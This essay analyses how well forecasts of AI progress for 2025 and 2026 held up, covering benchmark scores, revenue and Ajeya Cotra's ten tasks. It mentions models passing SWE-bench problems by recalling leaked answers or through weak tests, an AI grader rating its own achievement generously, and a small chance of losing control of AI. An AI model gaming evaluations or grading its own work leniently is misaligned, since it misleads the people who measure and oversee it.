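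Much of this depends on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and that a sceptic of such forecasts said the published version "is missing too much". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still see one jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

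Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters have now overreacted. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He also argues in *AI #194* that if no such event happens in 2027, people who gave it a real chance should lose some credibility but not all of it.

If the superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, a forecaster who gave that a 60% chance gains log₂(0.6/0.1), or about 2.6 bits, on a sceptic who gave it 10%. If it doesn't arrive that year, the sceptic gains log₂(0.9/0.4), or about 1.2 bits, on the forecaster. Between 60% and Mowshowitz's view, taken here as 40%, the gain is only about 0.6 bits either way, so the result will do little to settle their disagreement.

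## One-year forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The dispute over AI research in 2027 will take at least another year to settle, but one-year forecasts can be scored sooner. At the end of 2024 the website AI Digest asked people to predict published figures for the end of 2025, mostly benchmark scores. They predicted most of the benchmark scores fairly well, though the organizers had to annul one question and revise the answer to another. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecasting researcher who now works at METR, described ten tasks and estimated the chance that AI would be able to do each by the end of the year. Her tasks are closer than benchmarks to things people might want AI to do, but seven months later she couldn't say whether AI could do some of them.

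### The survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey of 421 people that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most already followed AI Digest, and they were not typical of the public. Epoch AI reports that half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, and three quarters thought it had a more than 10% chance of leading to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

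Two of the five benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The other three were:

- RE-Bench, seven machine-learning problems from METR, on which the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1;
- Cybench, 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions;
- OSWorld, about 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

The survey also asked about the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (a month's revenue times twelve) and the share of Americans who tell the pollster Gallup that computers or technology are the country's most important problem. The last column of the table shows the actual change divided by the change the median respondent expected, so 1 is a perfect forecast.

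| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change ÷ forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Company revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

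The two near-perfect forecasts were partly due to luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. About a third of the respondents answered before the announcement, and the two groups' opposite errors left the combined median almost exactly right. The 24% also came from OpenAI's own test, while the forecasts were scored against results from Epoch AI's test, on which o3 reached only 18.7%.

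The RE-Bench question covered all seven problems, but the 1.13 comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of them. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if tested, in which case the median forecast was too low. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82, the average of the problems' estimated maximum scores, which suggests they hadn't read the survey's background notes closely.

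Among the benchmarks, the forecast for Cybench had the largest error. Some respondents thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test because the scores would attract attention. The survey also quoted an outdated starting score of 35%, because the organizers didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents forecast a 27-point rise, to 62%. The same rise from 45% would have put the forecast at 72% and halved the error.

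The organizers' rules on repeated attempts also affected the starting scores. On SWE-bench Verified they accepted only a model's first attempt, because a working programmer can't see the hidden tests and pick the version that passes. So they excluded o3's announced 71.7%, which was the best of five attempts, although Epoch AI's analysis lists it as an alternative starting score. Solvers can see their scores as they work on RE-Bench, so the organizers accepted the best of 128 attempts there, if the total cost was no higher than a human expert's.

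### An annulled question and a revised answer

Four more questions concerned OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for rating its models' dangerous abilities from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would reach medium by the end of 2025 and a 65% chance that the model autonomy rating would. The median chance of reaching high by then was 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and 40% for persuasion.

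In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with one that did not cover persuasion. The company said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its limits on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse. With no rating to check, the organizers annulled the question. A literal judge might have resolved it "no", because it asked whether OpenAI would report a high rating by 31 December and the company reported none. Annulling was fairer, since the policy change was not evidence of how persuasive OpenAI's models had become. The cybersecurity and autonomy questions did not have this problem because OpenAI had raised both ratings before April.

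The weapons question was harder to resolve. The new framework covers only biological and chemical weapons, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to annul this question too, but in the final results it resolved yes. Epoch AI supports that result by citing the old framework, under which a model rates high if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating such a weapon. Epoch AI says GPT-5.2 seems to have met this standard.

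That decision greatly affects how good the forecasts look. The median probabilities for the three resolved questions have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. The average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. If the organizers had annulled the weapons question as they planned, the average would have been 0.14, and the same forecasters would have looked quite skilled.

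Epoch AI changed the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing it, and marked the edit but gave no reason. Somebody may have found a higher score from before the deadline, or the organizers may have changed their minds about which results to accept. Such disputes are likely because the benchmark keeps changing. Its maintainers replaced or altered most of the tasks in July 2025 and have since rewritten a tenth of the instructions. Another tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. A score from December therefore measures something different from the 24.5% that respondents started from.

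The revision doubled the median forecast's error, from 6.3 points to 12.6. It also moved AI's score from below to just above the 72.4% that computer science students had scored on the original tasks. The answer to a question about whether AI would match people on OSWorld by the end of 2025 could have changed from no to yes weeks after it seemed settled.

### SWE-bench Verified stops being useful

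The SWE-bench Verified question resolved without trouble at 80.9%, but the score had stopped measuring what forecasters thought it measured. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

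The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was tests that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the problem description. One problem described a single bug, but its tests came from a code change that fixed three.

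Those percentages imply about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If no legitimate solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, which is below the median forecast of 88% and only three points above the outcome. Epoch AI had considered this explanation for the overestimate but doubted it because its own estimate of the error rate was only 5% to 10%. AI 2027's forecast for the same benchmark was also too high, perhaps partly because of these flaws.

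The 84% isn't a firm limit, however, because models sometimes passed by remembering the answers. The problems come from public code that companies use for training, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the problem hadn't specified but a later release of the software had introduced. Nobody knows how much flawed tests lowered scores or how much leaked answers raised them.

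OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracts that recommendation and estimates that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, at least ten points of the 80.3% must have come from broken ones. Models could score on broken tasks because some tests were weak enough to pass incomplete work.

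Scores can also rise without any change in the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", records that in February 2026 Epoch upgraded the software that runs the models and raised their token limits, which improved scores significantly. A forecast of Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2026 would therefore be scored against a number that the upgrade had raised by several points.

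Judges can still look up the best score on SWE-bench Verified, so they don't have to annul questions about it. But the score is now a less reliable measure of programming ability, which those questions were meant to track.

### Benchmark scores and real-world effects

Epoch AI concluded that respondents forecast benchmark scores better than AI's effects on the world. The table supports this, with ratios between 0.8 and 1.7 for the benchmarks, 2.3 for revenue and 0.1 for public concern. Respondents could also give an interval that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average, 81% of the intervals for the five benchmarks contained it, compared with 58% for revenue and 73% for public concern. The interval evidence is limited, though, because only two real-world measures had intervals, and hundreds of people misjudging the same company's sales should count as one error.

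Part of the revenue error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The main reason for the miss is that revenue grew nearly fivefold, while the median respondent expected it to grow about 3.4-fold. Even from the correct starting point, 3.4-fold growth would have given about $22 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

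Some people may also have misread the question. Cotra, who came third in the survey, forecast $17 billion and later realized that she had taken "annualized" revenue to mean the total for the year. The total for 2025 was close to $17 billion. But she had calculated her forecast by multiplying the figure in the survey, as many others probably did, and that method gives the same number under either reading. Of the 33 people who explained their revenue forecasts, nine clearly meant annualized revenue, two clearly meant the yearly total, and 22 were too vague to tell.

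The figure for public concern depends on the months used. Concern had risen by less than half since 2024 according to the survey's figure of 0.625%. Cotra starts her 2026 forecast from Gallup's figure for December alone, 1%, which would mean that concern had more than doubled. The median forecast of 2% was too high by either figure.

Epoch AI suggests that people would forecast real-world effects better with more data on them. More data would have helped here because the revenue figure was outdated, but data on past revenue probably would not have let anyone predict that growth was about to speed up.

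AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says a naive reading of the benchmark results is that AI is on course to reach human level in 2030, since respondents were about right on the scores and their median date for human-level AI was 2030. But respondents who expected human-level AI after 2030 forecast the benchmarks equally well, so the same reasoning would confirm their dates too.

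### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again in January 2026. It covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up people's work (uplift). The forecast period ends on 31 December, and the organizers have not yet published any results.

Two of the new questions are meant to avoid the ceiling of a single benchmark. One asks for the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, and the other asks how fast METR's time horizon will double. Both have rules for the kinds of problems that arose in the 2025 survey. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a market on the same question, the judge uses METR's new tasks if they are a clear successor to the old ones and of comparable difficulty. If a model has seen the tasks in training, the judge adjusts or disqualifies its score. In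 Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, the judge may convert the scores or declare the question ambiguous if the meaning of the index changes.

Eli Lifland judges the forecasts for both years and chose the scoring method for 2025. He also forecast in the 2025 survey, but stayed anonymous on its leaderboard because of the conflict of interest.

The cost rule is unusually exact. An AI may spend no more on computing than a person would be paid for the same work. Suppose that a benchmark has ten problems, which cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 for people to solve, and an AI solves six. The judge adds up the costs of the six cheapest problems, which come to $2,100, and allows $600, the highest of those six costs, for each of the four failures. The AI's total budget is $4,500. The rule prevents a company from winning by spending huge sums on each problem,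 but it requires a human cost for every problem, which few benchmarks publish.

The answer to the doubling-time question depends on both the size and the timing of the records, because the judge fits a line to the logarithm of every record horizon in the preceding year. If the horizon rises from 5 hours in January to 20 in December, it has doubled twice in about twelve months, which suggests a doubling time of six months. With one more record of 5.5 hours, set nine months after the first, the fitted line gives 7.6 months, even though the first and last records are the same. One trader also noticed that METR's revised task set raised its estimates for late 2025, which makes growth during 2026 look slower.

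### Cotra's ten tasks

Cotra also made numerical forecasts for 2026. In the first, published in January on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, up from 4 hours 49 minutes. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March she considered her forecast much too low, and in Planned Obsolescence (2026) she guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if it could still be measured.

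She also doubted that the time one person needs for a task would remain a meaningful measure of difficulty. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among several programmers, but they can split a month-long project into pieces that take days. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore handle projects of almost any length by splitting them up. A colleague of hers suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need instead.

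The tasks she described don't depend on METR's tests. For each of five areas, she described an easier task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by 31 December, and a harder one that she put at about 20%. The table lists all ten, with her verdicts of 13 August from Planned Obsolescence (2026). She doesn't seem to have scored them since.

| Area | Task at about 80% | Verdict | Task at about 20% | Verdict |
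|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game play | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Win at Slay the Spire 2, a new card game, about as often as a top player | Not met |
| Logistics | Organize a child's party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not met |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video with two characters from one paragraph | Not quite met | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
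| Game design | Make a two-hour visual novel as good as the worst that sell | Probably met | Make a text game or visual novel that rivals named favourites of hers | Not met |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Met | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous, but met "in spirit" |

The Olympiad task was the easiest to judge because several systems got full marks, so it didn't matter which problem was hardest. Anthropic's Claude Fable finished a Pokémon game in June in about 50 hours of play, which Cotra thought wasn't far from a ten-year-old's time.

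It was unclear whether AI could organize a party, because she couldn't find an example of it doing the whole job, though it seems able to do every part, from sending invitations to ordering the cake. Perhaps nobody had set up the software, or perhaps it would cost more than a party is worth. In January she had allowed a budget similar to what a person would charge for the same work, so cost could easily decide the answer.

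The wording of the mathematics paper task left doubt about whether AI had completed it. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, but readers told Cotra that it couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper alone. Her task said "write a paper", although she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

The Slay the Spire task changed slightly between the two posts. In January the AI had to match a top player and got "some time" to learn the game. In August Cotra described the standard as a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is probably easier to reach. The change didn't affect the verdict, because the best public attempt, which used software built specially for the game, won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

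### AI models as graders

In January, Cotra said she would rely on friends who understood AI well if a task was too expensive to test. In August, she did much of the scoring with two AI models, Fable and OpenAI's Sol, which searched for evidence and suggested verdicts. She made the final decisions.

Fable rated it likely that AI had organized a party without anyone publicizing it, while Sol rated it unlikely. Fable also initially graded the four-minute video milestone as met, but when Cotra asked both models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. Fable was the more generous grader in both cases, and one of the achievements under review was its own Pokémon game. Two disagreements are too few to show a bias, but a forecaster who used only one of the models could have gotten a noticeably different score.

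Asking for examples was a good check because it turned an opinion into something Cotra could observe. It works less well for tasks people do in private. Thousands of parents might have let an AI plan a party without writing about it, and neither model could have found those cases.

### What ten questions can show

Suppose that the year had ended in August. A strict judge would accept only the two easier tasks that Cotra called met without reservation, Pokémon and the Olympiad, and none of the harder ones. Her mean Brier score would be

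(2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.04) / 10 = 0.22.

A generous judge would add the party, the visual novel and the mathematics paper, for four easier tasks and one harder one. The score would then be

(4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

A forecaster who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. Cotra would do barely better than that under the strict judge, while the generous judge would give her exactly the score that a well-calibrated forecaster expects from these probabilities. The two scores differ only because of three verdicts that reasonable people could dispute.

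Ten questions would be too few to tell much about calibration, even if nobody disputed the verdicts. Cotra made ten forecasts with 80% confidence, since giving a task a 20% chance means being 80% sure that AI won't manage it. The strict judge would find seven of them right and the generous judge eight. If the questions were independent, a forecaster who is right 80% of the time would have about a 20% chance of getting exactly seven right, and one who is right only 60% of the time would have about a 21% chance. A score of seven can't separate a well-calibrated forecaster from a badly overconfident one. With 40 independent questions, a pass mark of 29 would sort these two correctly more than 90% of the time.

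The number of right answers also doesn't show whether AI moved faster or slower than predicted. If AI moved much faster than Cotra expected, it might complete all five easier tasks and three of the harder ones. She would then be right on seven of the ten, the same score as under the strict reading, where AI had moved more slowly.

The number of completed tasks is more informative about pace. Cotra's probabilities imply that AI should complete five of the ten by the end of December (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). The generous judge counts five by mid-August, seven months into a forecast period of eleven and a half. Assuming a steady rate, that is about 64% faster than she predicted. The strict judge counts two, which is about a third slower. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, which is plausible but requires counting most of the unclear cases as successes.

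One year of results is an even weaker test of her forecasts of extreme events. She gave a 10% chance that AI could take over nearly all AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that people would lose control of some AI systems for good. If the first doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 1% chance will score only about 0.14 bits better than she does.

### Tasks that are easy to specify

Cotra didn't think the faster pace should automatically raise her estimates for those extreme events. She had chosen her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and she pointed out that such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI.

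A good reason to expect this is that when a task has a clear goal and a quick way to check success, a company can let a model attempt it thousands of times in training and reward the attempts that work. A proof checker or a game supplies that reward automatically. Nobody has an equivalent for organizing a wedding, where success depends on what the couple wanted and on people such as caterers, who may stop responding. Both tasks that Cotra marked as plainly met, the Olympiad problem and the Pokémon game, have a definite finish that a machine can detect.

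The size of the effect depends on how much the share of easily specified tasks differs between a list of milestones and the work that people care about. Suppose that AI can do 90% of easily specified tasks and 40% of the rest. It would succeed at 80% of the tasks on a list where four fifths are easy to specify, but at only 50% of the tasks in a job where one fifth are. A reader who took the first figure as a forecast of the second would overestimate how much of the job AI could do by 30 percentage points.

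Ease of checking also affects grading. People publish the result when an AI finishes a game or solves an Olympiad problem, but they may not report that one planned a party. Some of the gap between Cotra's mathematics and logistics tasks could therefore come from missing evidence. The wedding is probably a real failure, though, because Cotra reasoned that companies would gain a lot from an AI that could plan one and that she would have heard about it.

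Epoch AI's results show a similar pattern, since benchmarks consist of easily specified tasks. In RE-Bench, for example, an AI works on a well-defined problem and can track its progress by its score. Real AI research involves millions of lines of code and several projects at once, so a model that beats the reference solution might still be little help in a laboratory. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive at the rate optimists predict, but useful at the slower rate sceptics predict.

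The revenue figures don't fit that view. Customers paid AI companies almost twice as much as the median respondent had forecast, even though the respondents were more optimistic about AI than most people. Revenue is an imperfect proxy for usefulness, because some customers pay for experiments that they later abandon, but it does measure what people do with AI outside a test.
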